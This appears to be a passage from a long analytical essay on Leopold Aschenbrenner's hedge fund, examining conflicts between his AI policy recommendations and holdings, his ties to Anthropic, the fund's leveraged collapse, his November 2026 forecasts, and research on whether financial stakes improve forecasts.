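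Klumpp added additional informed speakers to the model, and his version may fit AI better. When there are enough of them, no single announcement moves the price much, so a speaker gains little by lying about whether the news is good or bad, and does best to buy on good news and report it truthfully. But he still has a reason to exaggerate how sure he is, so listeners should believe the direction of his report and ignore its confidence. For Aschenbrenner, this would mean taking seriously his view that AI will advance faster than the market expects, while discounting the certainty of "full-on superintelligence in 2028". However, Klumpp assumes that the speakers reach their views independently. AI researchers in San Francisco read the same papers and go to the same parties, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be in his model.

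### Policies that would help his holdings

The essays are largely about what the US government should do, and several of Aschenbrenner's 2024 recommendations would have raised the value of shares the fund later bought. According to Goldman, by October 2025 he was discussing AI privately with policymakers, investors and technology executives.

| Recommendation in the essays | Holdings it could affect | Likely effect |
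|---|---|---|
| Build power plants quickly, especially on US natural gas | Bloom Energy, Vistra, Talen, Constellation | Helps most of them |
| Build the largest computing clusters in the United States | Core Scientific, IREN, CoreWeave, Cipher Mining | Helps |
| Keep ahead of China | Most AI suppliers, and Intel | Helps if it raises spending |
| Protect AI laboratories against spies | Anthropic | Adds costs and may slow it down |
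| Put AGI development under government direction | Anthropic; suppliers of power and computing | Could hurt Anthropic; suppliers could still gain |
| Use part of the US lead to make AI safe | Anthropic and most suppliers | Delays revenue |

The essays match the fund's holdings most closely on power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, summarises the essays as arguing that only abundant US natural gas could power a trillion-dollar cluster, despite the climate pledges of the largest cloud companies. This summary is slightly too strong, since the essays also propose deregulation to speed up solar, batteries and nuclear power, but they do treat gas as the quickest route. Greater use of gas would benefit Bloom, the fund's largest disclosed shareholding in March 2026, because Bloom's fuel cells run mainly on natural gas.

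The fund also held several companies that would benefit from data centre construction in America. Fortune (2026) lists Cipher Mining and CoreWeave among its new or larger positions. Bloom, CoreWeave, IREN and Core Scientific together made up 58% of the value of the shares disclosed in the March 2026 filing. Persuading Washington to approve power plants and data centres faster would have helped these four companies.

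The match is weaker outside the filing. SK Hynix is South Korean and Nebius is based in Amsterdam. Both gain from AI spending in many countries, so they depend less on a policy that favours American sites. Intel also matches only in part. The fund's calls gained value after the US government bought a stake in the company, the kind of industrial policy that a race with China encourages, but the essays treat American chip factories as less urgent than American data centres.

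Some of the essays' main proposals would have been bad for Anthropic's shareholders. In a summary that chanamessinger quotes, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Aschenbrenner sees at least "soft" nationalization as the only way to avoid a race. The government would then protect the country's lead and use it to leave a margin of safety during the transition to superintelligence. A private company under government direction might have to share its technology or accept limits on its profits. Companies that supply electricity and computing would face less risk, because a government project would need both.

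Someone writing only to enrich a future fund would probably have left those proposals out. Aschenbrenner had also pressed for tighter security at OpenAI, which gave him a formal warning for it. chanamessinger acknowledges that Aschenbrenner wants a large lead over China so that the United States won't have to cut corners on safety, and she thinks protecting secrets would add little risk. But she worries that the essays also imply that the United States must keep improving its AI faster than China does, and that they would give the government strong reasons to hurry if the lead shrank to a couple of months.

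The essays came out months before the fund's first known holdings, which limits what the comparison can prove. An investor who believed electricity would be scarce would recommend building power plants and also buy electricity companies, whether he was honest or cynical. His policy advice since then is a better test, especially on government control of AI laboratories, because he now owns a stake worth billions of dollars in one. If he argued against the controls he favoured in 2024 without giving new reasons, the suspicion of bias would be much stronger.

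### Coming to believe what pays

Evidence that Aschenbrenner is sincere does not rule out the concern that the fund has changed what he believes. Suppose he reads two reports, one suggesting that AI progress is slowing and the other that it is speeding up. If the first is right, he may lose most of his wealth, disappoint investors who are also friends, and have to let staff go. He could check the first report for mistakes and accept the second without checking it, all without lying to anyone. A later section considers whether financial stakes affect forecasts in this way.

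The fund also makes it harder for Aschenbrenner to change his mind. He named it after his essays, raised money on their thesis and chose investments that depend on that thesis being right. If he abandoned the forecast, he would have to sell those investments and explain to investors why they should stay, whereas a salaried researcher would only have to admit the change of mind in print.

The fund gives him a financial reason to be accurate, mainly on questions that markets settle quickly, such as next quarter's demand for memory chips, because a trader who ignores bad news loses money. It gives him much less reason to be accurate about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or whether AI is safe. If he underestimated the risk of a catastrophe, his returns would not suffer for it before any catastrophe happened.

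### His ties to AI companies

Aschenbrenner married Avital Balwit on the weekend after the sale to Citadel. She is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the link between him and the rest of the company's management. According to 量子位's *Anthropic老大的唯一直属员工，就是AI股神的未婚妻* (2026), she is his only direct report. Someone in that job would probably hear early about funding rounds, new models and contracts for computing power. Such news could affect the value of the fund's shares in Anthropic and in chip, power and data-centre companies.

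They met at the FTX Future Fund, before either worked for an AI company, so the relationship doesn't appear to have begun as a way to get information. But the conflict has grown with the fund's stake in Anthropic, which now probably makes up more than half of the fund's money.

Aschenbrenner also has friends at the AI labs. His former roommate, Sholto Douglas, leads technical work at Anthropic on reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results. Douglas discussed the essays with him, according to Goldman. Aschenbrenner also hosted happy hours for OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, according to Roytburg. He shared an office with Patel.

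Two of his first backers, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, moved to Meta. Goldman described Friedman as the head of Meta's AI products in October 2025, and Hedgeweek later reported that he and Gross were involved in its AI work. Meta competes with Anthropic and is one of the largest buyers of chips and data-centre capacity. Knowledge of its spending plans would be valuable to a fund that invests in its suppliers.

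Aschenbrenner has been accused of sharing confidential information before he had a fund. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party he told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard it themselves. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false", and Wang also denied it. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over a different matter. Even if the story is true, it describes an indiscretion and doesn't involve a trade.

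No one has shown that Aschenbrenner or the fund misused confidential information from Balwit, his friends or his backers. The SEC's subpoenas to the fund's banks are not a finding that it did. His ties gave him opportunities to learn things the market didn't know, but they don't show that anyone told him such things or that he traded on them. US law often forbids such trading.

The fund has said little in public about how it deals with these ties. In an August statement reported by Parmar and colleagues, it called itself "a highly-regulated business". As a registered adviser, it is required to have written policies against misusing nonpublic information, so it presumably has some, but it hasn't published rules that cover his marriage or friendships. Such rules could bar him from decisions about Anthropic shares, or restrict trades in Anthropic's suppliers before major announcements. Neither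 the fund nor Anthropic replied when Roytburg asked for comment for an article about the wedding.

The new chief compliance officer is the most relevant safeguard the fund has announced, since compliance officers normally check trades and personal conflicts. Before the appointment, a former OpenAI colleague told Goldman that he wouldn't invest with someone so young and inexperienced without "really strong governance in place". Outsiders still can't judge whether the officer could stop Aschenbrenner from making a trade.

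### What his defenders can reply

Aschenbrenner held his views before he started the fund. While still at OpenAI, he gave a talk to the whole company that previewed themes of the essays, a former employee told Goldman. chanamessinger also credits him for giving up his OpenAI equity, which he could have kept by signing an agreement. That suggests he can resist a financial incentive.

This is a good answer to the charge that he invented the forecast to sell a fund, but it is less useful for judging what he has said since. He already had backers for the firm when he published the essays, and he was managing billions of dollars when he made his 2028 forecast. Having money at stake can also make someone less willing to give up a belief he first held for other reasons.

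Another reply is that pointing to Aschenbrenner's holdings doesn't show that his arguments are wrong. If he says that American power generation has barely grown in a decade, anyone can look up the figures. But some of his case depends on trust. In his essays, he claims that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understand what is coming. Readers outside that group can't easily check what its members know, so they have more reason to ask what he stands to gain.

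Informed people without a stake are also hard to find. One AI governance expert told Goldman that the essays' ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories, where many employees own shares in their companies. Academics may depend on grants from people with strong views about AI, and safety organisations raise money by warning of danger. If the public ignored everyone with a stake, it would no longer hear from most of the people who understand the technology.

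On the Effective Altruism Forum, huw made a similar argument about Anthropic's ties to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He accepted that some close connections are inevitable, because few people outside the effective altruism community fund AI safety or work in it. But he didn't think this made them acceptable, and he wanted Anthropic to try harder to find independent auditors. The same reasoning applies to Aschenbrenner. He knows many people at the laboratories because the field is small, but that doesn't explain why he needs to run a fund that trades shares in the laboratories and their suppliers.

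His stake also differs from that of a typical AI lab employee. An employee with Anthropic shares has a known interest in Anthropic doing well. Aschenbrenner's interest can change from week to week, includes positions that no public filing covers, and is increased by the fees he earns on other people's money. He could reduce the problem by disclosing his relevant positions whenever he publishes a forecast or advises an official.

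The fund might also do some good. chanamessinger suggested it could give Aschenbrenner a deeper understanding of the industry and so improve his policy advice. She added that AI safety needs a wider range of donors, and that his profits could be very valuable if he meant to give them to such causes. But she had grown warier of plans to "become a billionaire to save the world". Aschenbrenner had seen one such plan fail at the FTX Future Fund.

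## Whether the fund's holdings and returns test his forecasts

The fund's returns are a weak test of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, because it could make or lose a lot of money on AI shares whether AGI was two years away or twenty. Some commentators have still treated them as a test. In June 2026, after the fund had gained 270% in five months, Zakomoldina wrote in *The 24 year old AI Nostradamus fund is up 270* that its performance "fully confirms" Wall Street's interest in his forecasts. By the end of July, The Next Web noted, commentators were joking that a firm called Situational Awareness had missed the risk in its own portfolio.

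### How closely the holdings follow the essays

Most of the fund's main positions follow from the essays. Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness* traces them to his belief that demand for computing would be enormous and that electricity and chip factories would limit supply. An investor who believed that would buy whatever was scarce, and the fund bought power producers, then former bitcoin miners with grid connections, then the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. The essays named high-bandwidth memory as a bottleneck, and the fund owned SK Hynix, which makes it.

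Other positions follow from his forecasts only with an extra step of reasoning. The essays did not single out flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, but the fund bet heavily on two companies that make it, SanDisk and Kioxia. Aschenbrenner explained in the November letter, which 晓静 (2026) describes in detail in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, that he expects a shortage of faster working memory to push AI companies towards flash. The software shorts rest on the idea that companies will buy fewer subscriptions once AI does the work of the people who use them.

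The holdings, however, test only some of his forecasts. Dubach, who checked the essays' forecasts in May 2026, found that they had done better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had asked in the essays whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, expecting the answer to be no. By the time Dubach wrote, a data-centre project planned to reach 5 gigawatts was under construction there, and the US government had authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to Emirati and Saudi companies. The fund lost nothing by this mistake and may have gained, since data centres in the Gulf also need memory chips.

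### The puts on Nvidia

The fund's Nvidia position is harder to reconcile with the essays. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that Nvidia would be the first company to benefit, but in March 2026 the fund owned almost no Nvidia shares and held puts covering $1.57 billion of them, along with puts on other chipmakers.

He may have meant the puts as a hedge for the fund's other AI shares. According to 晓静, he hedged in a similar way when he sold Micron short to protect the fund's holdings in SK Hynix and Kioxia. Someone who expects a memory shortage would not normally bet against a memory maker, so the short makes sense only as a hedge or as a bet that the other two would do better.

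He may instead have thought that other suppliers would take more of the profits. In the letter he argued that AI will learn to design chips and replace the software that ties customers to Nvidia, and that the company will not last more than a few years in its current form. But he also expected Nvidia to sell more chips over the next year or two than the market assumed, according to Huxiu's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026). A put that expired within that time would be a poor bet on a later decline.

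Or he may have found chip shares too expensive. A company whose profits double can still be a bad investment if investors priced its shares expecting profits to triple.

The timing of the puts counts against a settled belief that Nvidia would lose out. They appeared in the September 2025 filing, were gone by December and reappeared in much larger size in March. An investor convinced of a long decline would have had little reason to drop the bet for a quarter. A hedge or a view on the share price would fit better, since both change with the market. The filings don't show which it was, because they omit the terms of the puts and most of what the puts might have been protecting.

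The fund's Micron position shows how misleading the filings can be. On 30 June the fund reported about $5.6 billion of Micron shares, which looks like a huge bet that the price would rise. Yet by Aschenbrenner's account, the fund was short Micron during the July crisis. Both can be true, since the form omits short positions and the fund could have reversed its position within weeks. From the June filing alone, an outsider could not have known whether a fall in Micron's share price would help or hurt the fund.

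If the fund still held its March puts in July, they seem to have given it little protection. Huxiu's *24岁“AI先知”陨落，基金享年两岁* (2026) applied July's price falls to the US shares in the March filing and estimated a loss of $4.7–5.5 billion, 93% of it on eight companies tied to AI infrastructure. Although the main index of semiconductor shares fell 25% that month, chip shares had risen sharply since March, which made puts on chipmakers less useful. Suppose a share cost $100 when the fund bought the right to sell it at that price. If it rose to $150 and then fell 25%, it would still be worth $112.50, and the put would pay nothing at expiry.

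### What the gains and losses measure

An investor can make a great deal of money from AI without predicting it. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, recalls buying Nvidia shares in 2018 for reasons "entirely unrelated to AI". The boom that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022 helped make them worth about twenty times what he paid, but that gain is not evidence that he foresaw ChatGPT.

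Aschenbrenner published his forecasts beforehand, and some have held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, who credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget by 2027 and that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Witt writes that both have happened. Anyone can check such claims against spending figures and test results, without looking at the fund.

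The fund's returns add little on the question of AGI itself. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by 2028. AI shares might soar in early 2026 with a probability of 60% if it is coming, and 50% if it is not, because a building boom alone would lift them. By Bayes' rule, the reader who sees them soar should raise the estimate to

(0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

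These numbers are invented, but anyone who treats the gain as much stronger evidence for his forecasts needs to explain why AI shares would have been very unlikely to rise without AGI on the way. The July loss is also limited evidence against him, because AI shares could fall even if AGI were on the way.

Returns are better evidence about which companies benefit from AI. Damodaran argues that companies building data centres, their suppliers and firms selling AI products all gain from a large AI market, but that their interests are starting to diverge. For example, the rent on AI chips is income for Nebius and a cost for Anthropic. Aschenbrenner bought both Anthropic and Kioxia because he expected rapid progress in AI. At the price of its November share sale, Anthropic had returned about 14.8 times the fund's first investment, according to 晓静, while Kioxia had fallen by about 80%, according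 to iFeng's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

An investor must also know something that the price does not already reflect. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026. If investors have already priced in $160 billion by the end of 2027, revenue could double and shareholders would still earn only an ordinary return. The fund's early purchases are its best evidence of such knowledge. It bought SK Hynix at around 180,000 won a share, before it rose to about 2.9 million won, and Anthropic when investors valued the company at about $60 billion. Few investors can have expected what followed. By 2026, buying AI suppliers and selling software shares had become a popular trade, so later gains are weaker evidence of Aschenbrenner's foresight.

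SK Hynix has since lost nearly two-thirds of its gain. Someone who bought when the fund did, without borrowing, and held on would still have about six times their money. The fund sold shares to Citadel at the end of July, and those shares rose 15% to 29% about a day later, according to Huxiu. A 20% rise on a portfolio of about $16 billion would have been worth $3.2 billion.

His supporters can fairly say that he had to sell at a bad moment. But the July rebound does not confirm his forecast, because prices often recover once everyone knows that a forced seller has finished. Damodaran reports that technology shares also tumbled in the first week of November, when the Nasdaq lost close to 6% in a day, and that fall should count against him if the rebound counts in his favour.

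Elon Musk similarly distinguished direction from timing in two posts on X in late November. In the first, iFeng reports, he joked that the fund should rename itself to show it lacked situational awareness, and added that he knew about hubris himself. A few hours later he wrote that Aschenbrenner was right that superintelligence and robots will far surpass everything humans do, but that timing matters enormously when an exponential curve swings so violently.

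Musk was already more optimistic than Aschenbrenner, so his agreement about direction is not independent confirmation. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him as expecting AGI by the end of 2026. His point about timing carries more weight because readers can accept it without sharing that optimism. Musk also has a personal interest, because he runs Tesla and SpaceX, which Aschenbrenner named among the companies that could lose most of their value.

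### Damodaran on debt and luck

Damodaran published his analysis of the collapse, *The Situational Awareness Blow-up*, on 10 August. According to Knab's summary, he acknowledges that Aschenbrenner knows more about AI than he ever will. He accepts borrowing in principle but objects to borrowing as much as possible to back a story about the whole economy that still faced large business, political and regulatory obstacles.

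Damodaran's main idea is what he calls truncation risk, the risk that debt will force an investor to sell before the market comes to share their view, leaving them unable to profit if they turn out to be right. Shares, unlike some bonds and derivatives, have no maturity date on which the price must match the true value, so the wait can outlast any loan. He thinks that with less debt the fund would have had a bad July but survived it.

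The figures in the November letter support him. 晓静 reports that the fund held about $1.60 of long positions and $1 of short positions for each dollar of capital. At those sizes, a 25% fall in the longs would cost 40% of its capital and a 27% rise in the shorts another 27%, for a total of 67%, the fund's July loss. The actual price moves were less uniform. Micron fell, while the software and outsourcing shares the fund had shorted rose by 30% to 50%. Press reports of fourfold leverage may describe a later point, when losses had shrunk the capital. With positions half as large, the same price moves would have cost about a third of the fund, which it could probably have survived without being forced to sell. It would also have gained far less than 439% in the first half of the year.

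The loss still counts against Aschenbrenner's judgement about prices. By borrowing so much, he was betting that AI shares would not fall far before they rose, and he was wrong.

*The Art of Blowing Up* (Petersen, 2026) places the fund in a long line of collapses that combined too much borrowing with too few kinds of investment. One was Amaranth, which lost about $6 billion on natural gas in 2006. People learned little about the future of natural gas from its collapse. Damodaran doesn't attribute the July losses to youth, because Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates and a founder who had traded for decades, failed in much the same way.

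He also argues that investors could have seen the warning signs on 19 June, when the fund was at its peak. One was its short history, because he thinks it takes decades to tell skill from luck. Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, and this margin typically varies by 20 points from year to year. By a common statistical rule, the average margin is evidence of skill only if it is at least twice its standard error, which is 20 points divided by the square root of the number of years. Meeting that test takes 16 years, or 64 if the margin varies by 40 points.

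Aschenbrenner's margin was far larger than 10 points, but his results also varied far more. His positions tended to rise and fall together, so dozens of them provided little more evidence than a few large bets would have. Damodaran thinks momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while, may explain much of both the rise and the fall. That is plausible for the first half of 2026, but less convincing for the fund's first purchases of Anthropic and SK Hynix, which came before most of the two companies' rise in value.

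### What he forecast in November 2026

Aschenbrenner's 167-page letter of 24 November contains more precise forecasts than the essays. He starts from the essays' estimate of tenfold growth a year, with chips and algorithms contributing equally, and adds that AI has begun to speed up the work on algorithms.

His evidence comes mainly from the AI labs. At Anthropic, AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. The evaluator METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's estimate is the strongest evidence here because it measures progress in the models rather than how much the agents work.

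Aschenbrenner concludes that algorithms are now improving two to three times as fast as they used to, and AI overall 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The overall figure is lower because half the usual growth comes from chips, and that half has not sped up. For 2027 he expects two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three. If chips kept to their usual pace, producing three years' progress in one would require algorithms to improve five times as fast as normal, compared with the two to three times he estimates now.

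| Subject | Essays, June 2024 | Letter, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | AGI plausible by 2027, able to do an AI researcher's job | Claude does half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Before the end of the decade | 2028 |
| Money | AI investment above $1 trillion a year by 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue at a combined rate above $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 |

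Aschenbrenner's forecast dates have barely changed. According to the Irish Times' *The 24-year-old AI prophet who learned the oldest rule of investing* (2026), he argued in the essays that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. Stock Alarm, in a table, interprets the essays as pointing to 2028 or 2029. He has become more confident, since he now gives a single year instead of a range.

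Aschenbrenner's most striking dates come from his least certain curve, the one for Claude's automation of research. According to iFeng, he acknowledges that he assumed this curve and did not fit it to data. Others could check how well a fitted curve matches past measurements, but he chose this curve's shape himself and read the dates off it, so "95% by November 2027" expresses his judgement in the form of a calculation. He also concedes that researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips.

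iFeng calculates that the two laboratories' revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in roughly a year to meet the forecast. Aschenbrenner says investors expect Anthropic's revenue to reach only $120–200 billion a year by the end of 2027, which he thinks would correspond to 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. What he calls a naive model, in which revenue follows progress as it has in the past, gives $6.3 trillion for the two laboratories, about a fifth of the $30 trillion he says the world pays its white-collar workers. His forecast of $1 trillion is much lower, but a model that gives such a high figure is weak support for it.

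He also describes how 50,000 people each spending $20 million a year on Claude would provide the whole $1 trillion. The fund spends far less per person. 晓静 reports that in mid-November it was spending on Claude at a rate of about $18 million a year, or $600,000 for each of its roughly 30 employees. Researchers at Anthropic use far more, but Huxiu points out that he values their use at the prices customers pay, which are much higher than what it costs Anthropic.

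### Which claims favour his holdings

The letter is optimistic about nearly everything the fund owns.

| Forecast in the letter | The fund's position | Effect if investors believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could be among the world's most profitable companies by the end of 2027 | Its largest holding | Gain |
| Rents for AI chips will rise to hundreds of dollars an hour | Shares in SharonAI and IREN, calls on Nebius | Gain |
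| Memory will stay scarce | Calls on SanDisk and a memory fund | Gain |
| About 400 companies in the S&P 500 will end up worth little | No short positions | No direct gain |
| Bonds, property and gold will fall | None disclosed | No visible gain |

The fund's public positions date from 30 September and may have changed. The fund has stopped selling short, so it does not benefit directly from the warnings about other companies, but those warnings could make Anthropic look safer by comparison.

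Some of his claims don't match other sources. He wrote that the short-term rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, had risen above $5 an hour. iFeng reports that Ornn Data put it at $3.10 on 25 November and that traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected $2.16 in December 2028. He also wrote that Nvidia had guaranteed SharonAI at least $4.9 billion of revenue. According to SharonAI's filing, $4.88 billion is the maximum, and the amount depends on delivery and on how much of the time the equipment runs. That mistake favours his own investment, since SharonAI was the fund's largest disclosed public holding in September.

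It is less clear that Aschenbrenner was wrong to say Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash. The fact-checking site FourWeekMBA objected because Anthropic's filing showed $131.9 billion at the end of September. But the company raised about $81 billion from its share sale six days before the date on the letter, and the two sums add up to about $213 billion.

A more serious criticism of his reasoning is that if AI destroys Nvidia's advantage by making engineering expertise cheap, as he expects, competitors might also use it to catch up with Anthropic. The investor Gavin Baker, who praised the letter, warned that all three of the fund's main bets depend on the leading laboratories keeping their pricing power. Aschenbrenner answers that Anthropic is more like a maker of jet engines than an airline, because each new model can do work that earlier ones couldn't, so the leaders may pull further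 ahead. This might be true while models improve quickly, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia couldn't use the same models to stay ahead in chips.

In his essays, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take control of AGI development around 2027 or 2028, but Huxiu also notes that he does not allow for this in his investment timetable. Anthropic's shareholders would have good reason to ask how much a company under government direction could earn.

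### Keeping the forecast after a 65% loss

Sincere belief is enough to explain why he kept his forecast. Share prices fell in July because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, which was little evidence about whether AI could automate research. METR's estimate then gave him some reason to become more confident. He also gave up borrowing and short selling, the practices that the loss had most clearly discredited. Varun quotes him admitting to "an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards other investors and saying that "the market humbled us."

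But the same facts could also mean that Aschenbrenner is too committed to change his mind. People who have put years of work and most of their money into a plan often commit more to it after a setback, because giving up would make the loss final. Aschenbrenner has concentrated the fund further in Anthropic and made his forecast more specific. Such a commitment might also lead him to give more weight to evidence of faster progress than to the shortage of chips for experiments.

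Aschenbrenner also had a business reason to stay optimistic. He had discussed raising money in 2027, and existing investors will eventually be free to leave. A forecast that 2027 will bring three years of progress gives them a reason to wait. The headline on 晓静's article makes this point by describing him as asking heaven to lend him one more year.

He may have all of these motives, and his refusal to move the dates does not show which matters most. His precise forecasts are modest evidence against a purely commercial motive, since a manager who only wanted to keep investors could have promised great things by 2030, which no one could disprove for four years. Aschenbrenner wrote that in a year's time either the fund or the market would be badly embarrassed. Anthropic is now a public company, so its accounts for 2027 will show whether its revenue came close to his forecast. But only Anthropic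 can measure how much of its research Claude has taken over, and people would still have to agree on what counts as 95%.

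## Whether people with money at stake forecast better

The evidence is mixed on whether a financial stake makes forecasts more accurate. There is clearer evidence that people who gain by convincing others tend to convince themselves as well, even when researchers also pay them to be accurate. Aschenbrenner has an incentive to be accurate, because the fund makes money when he judges prices correctly, and an incentive to persuade, because he can also benefit when investors and officials adopt his views. The research covers share analysts, bettors and debaters, most of whom had far less at stake than he does and found out much sooner whether they were right.

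### Share analysts who own what they cover

Readers seem to trust authors more when they have invested their own money. *Skin in the Game* (Campbell, DeAngelis and Moon, 2016) studied amateur analysts on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish articles about shares. Shares gained an extra 0.4% over two days when the author disclosed a long position, and lost 1.2% when the author disclosed a short one. The researchers controlled for each article's tone, length and numerical content and for other news about the company, so owners' more enthusiastic writing does not fully explain the effect.

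They also found no sign that readers discounted the opinions of authors with financial positions. Readers responded more strongly to these authors, mainly when an author wrote against his own position, such as by criticising a share he owned. By that standard, readers should give more weight to Aschenbrenner's warnings about AI companies he owns shares in than to his praise of Anthropic.

These price moves measure what readers believed, and readers can be wrong. Likewise, the 6.4% rise in Nebius after the fund disclosed its stake shows Aschenbrenner's influence but is little evidence of his accuracy. *Social Media Analysts' Skill* finds that such amateur analysts tend to assume recent trends will continue and to follow one another, but that their expectations are not systematically wrong. The more skilled ones specialise in particular companies or industries, which mildly favours someone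 who knows AI as well as Aschenbrenner does.

*Analysts' stock ownership and stock recommendations* (Chan, Lin and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on professionals. The paper compares analysts who owned shares in a company they covered with analysts who did not, using reports that 74 firms published between 2003 and 2012, according to a legal summary by Freewritings (2018). The owners put more effort into covering the company and made more informative recommendations, but they also set higher target prices (the prices they expected the shares to reach). Bradley (2018), in *Discussion of "analyst stock ownership and stock recommendations"*, concludes that the findings fit both the view that ownership is a sign of credibility and the view that it is a conflict of interest.

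In studies like this one, a more "informative" recommendation is usually one that moves prices further, which is again partly a measure of readers' trust. The owners also already had more experience and a better forecasting record, so their advice might have been better even if they had owned nothing.

If Aschenbrenner resembles these analysts, his choice of companies deserves more trust than his figures for how much they will earn. The model of informed speakers discussed earlier led to similar advice, to believe the direction of a forecast and discount its confidence. But the analysts covered companies that publish accounts every quarter, and target prices are usually set for about a year ahead. Optimism could distort a forecast of superintelligence in 2028 much more.

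Readers also can't assume that a forecaster who owns a stock will keep it. Chan and colleagues found that 56% of the analysts who owned a stock sold their holding while still telling clients to buy it, which the rules on analysts prohibit. Form 13F would not show a similar sale by the fund until weeks after the quarter ended.

### Real money and play money

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. If risking money makes people forecast better, real-money markets should be more accurate than play-money markets. But real money also gives rich traders more influence, whatever their skill, while traders in a play-money market can build up wealth only by forecasting correctly.

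*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money market, TradeSports, with a play-money market, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games. NewsFutures traders got their play money free, and the richest could use it to bid for a few prizes worth several hundred dollars. The TradeSports favourite won 65.9% of the games and the NewsFutures favourite won 66.8%. On average, TradeSports gave the losing team a 43.9% chance of winning and NewsFutures gave it 43.6%, a negligible difference. Both markets did better than about 99% of the 1,947 people in a forecasting contest on the same games.

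The lead author co-founded NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result. However, his co-author Justin Wolfers had bet him a bottle of wine that real money would win, as Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*. A more serious limit is that football was an easy test for play money, because newspapers and television cover the sport so thoroughly that traders could be well informed without much work. The two markets' prices differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average, which left little room for a large difference in accuracy.

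Money may matter more when information is harder to find. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, by Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, reports that a 2005 study by Rosenbloom and Notz again found no difference between real-money and play-money markets for American team sports. But real-money markets better predicted whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, as well as the outcomes of a small set of other events that included politics and tennis. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that everyone could already learn what to expect in team sports from bookmakers' odds, while on other subjects well-informed people chose the markets where they could profit.

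Gruca and his colleagues then compared play-money and real-money forecasts of box-office sales for 19 films and found no significant difference in accuracy. The play-money forecasts missed by an average of 31% and the real-money ones by 41%, but 19 films are too few to show that play money was better. The real-money traders also had little at stake. None could invest more than $500, and in nine of the markets all the traders were students whom the organisers had given $5 or $10.

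More recent figures are consistent with the football study. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reviewed 1,141 questions on Hypermind, the play-money market he now runs. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Hypermind scored 0.119. The real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi scored 0.155 and 0.151 after he adjusted for the mix of topics. But the three markets rarely had the same question open over the same period, so he claims only that they are about equally accurate.

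He also points to the Good Judgment Project, a four-year forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the early 2010s. The project paid volunteers a few hundred dollars and scored every forecast, and its best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. This shows that people can forecast very well without a large stake, but it doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the forecasters also had training, teammates and regular scores.

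None of this work shows whether a stake improves one person's judgement, because a market combines the views of many people. If one trader wants the home team to win and another wants the visitors to win, their biases can cancel out and leave an accurate price. When Aschenbrenner makes a forecast alone, no one else's bias offsets any he has.

### Heavy traders in the 2024 election

The strongest recent evidence that stakes improve forecasts comes from data on individual traders. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed $338 million of purchases on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US presidential election and compared each trader's bets with how the trader's neighbourhood voted. Casual traders' bets leaned towards the local favourite by about 7 percentage points. The lean disappeared among people who had made more than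 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the money.

A separate comparison suggests that political preferences influence traders' bets more when stakes are capped at small amounts. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

Kalshi's prices also beat forecasts based on polls. In the national race, Kalshi and three other markets without low limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while PredictIt scored 0.219 and the polling models between 0.241 and 0.252. The gap between the four markets and the polling models amounts to giving Trump, who won, a chance of nearly 60% instead of 50%, and one election isn't enough to show which estimate was better. The results for individual states and Senate seats add some evidence, though polling errors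 tend to repeat from one state to the next. In 24 House races, where traders had spent less than $250,000 in total, a polling model did better than Kalshi.

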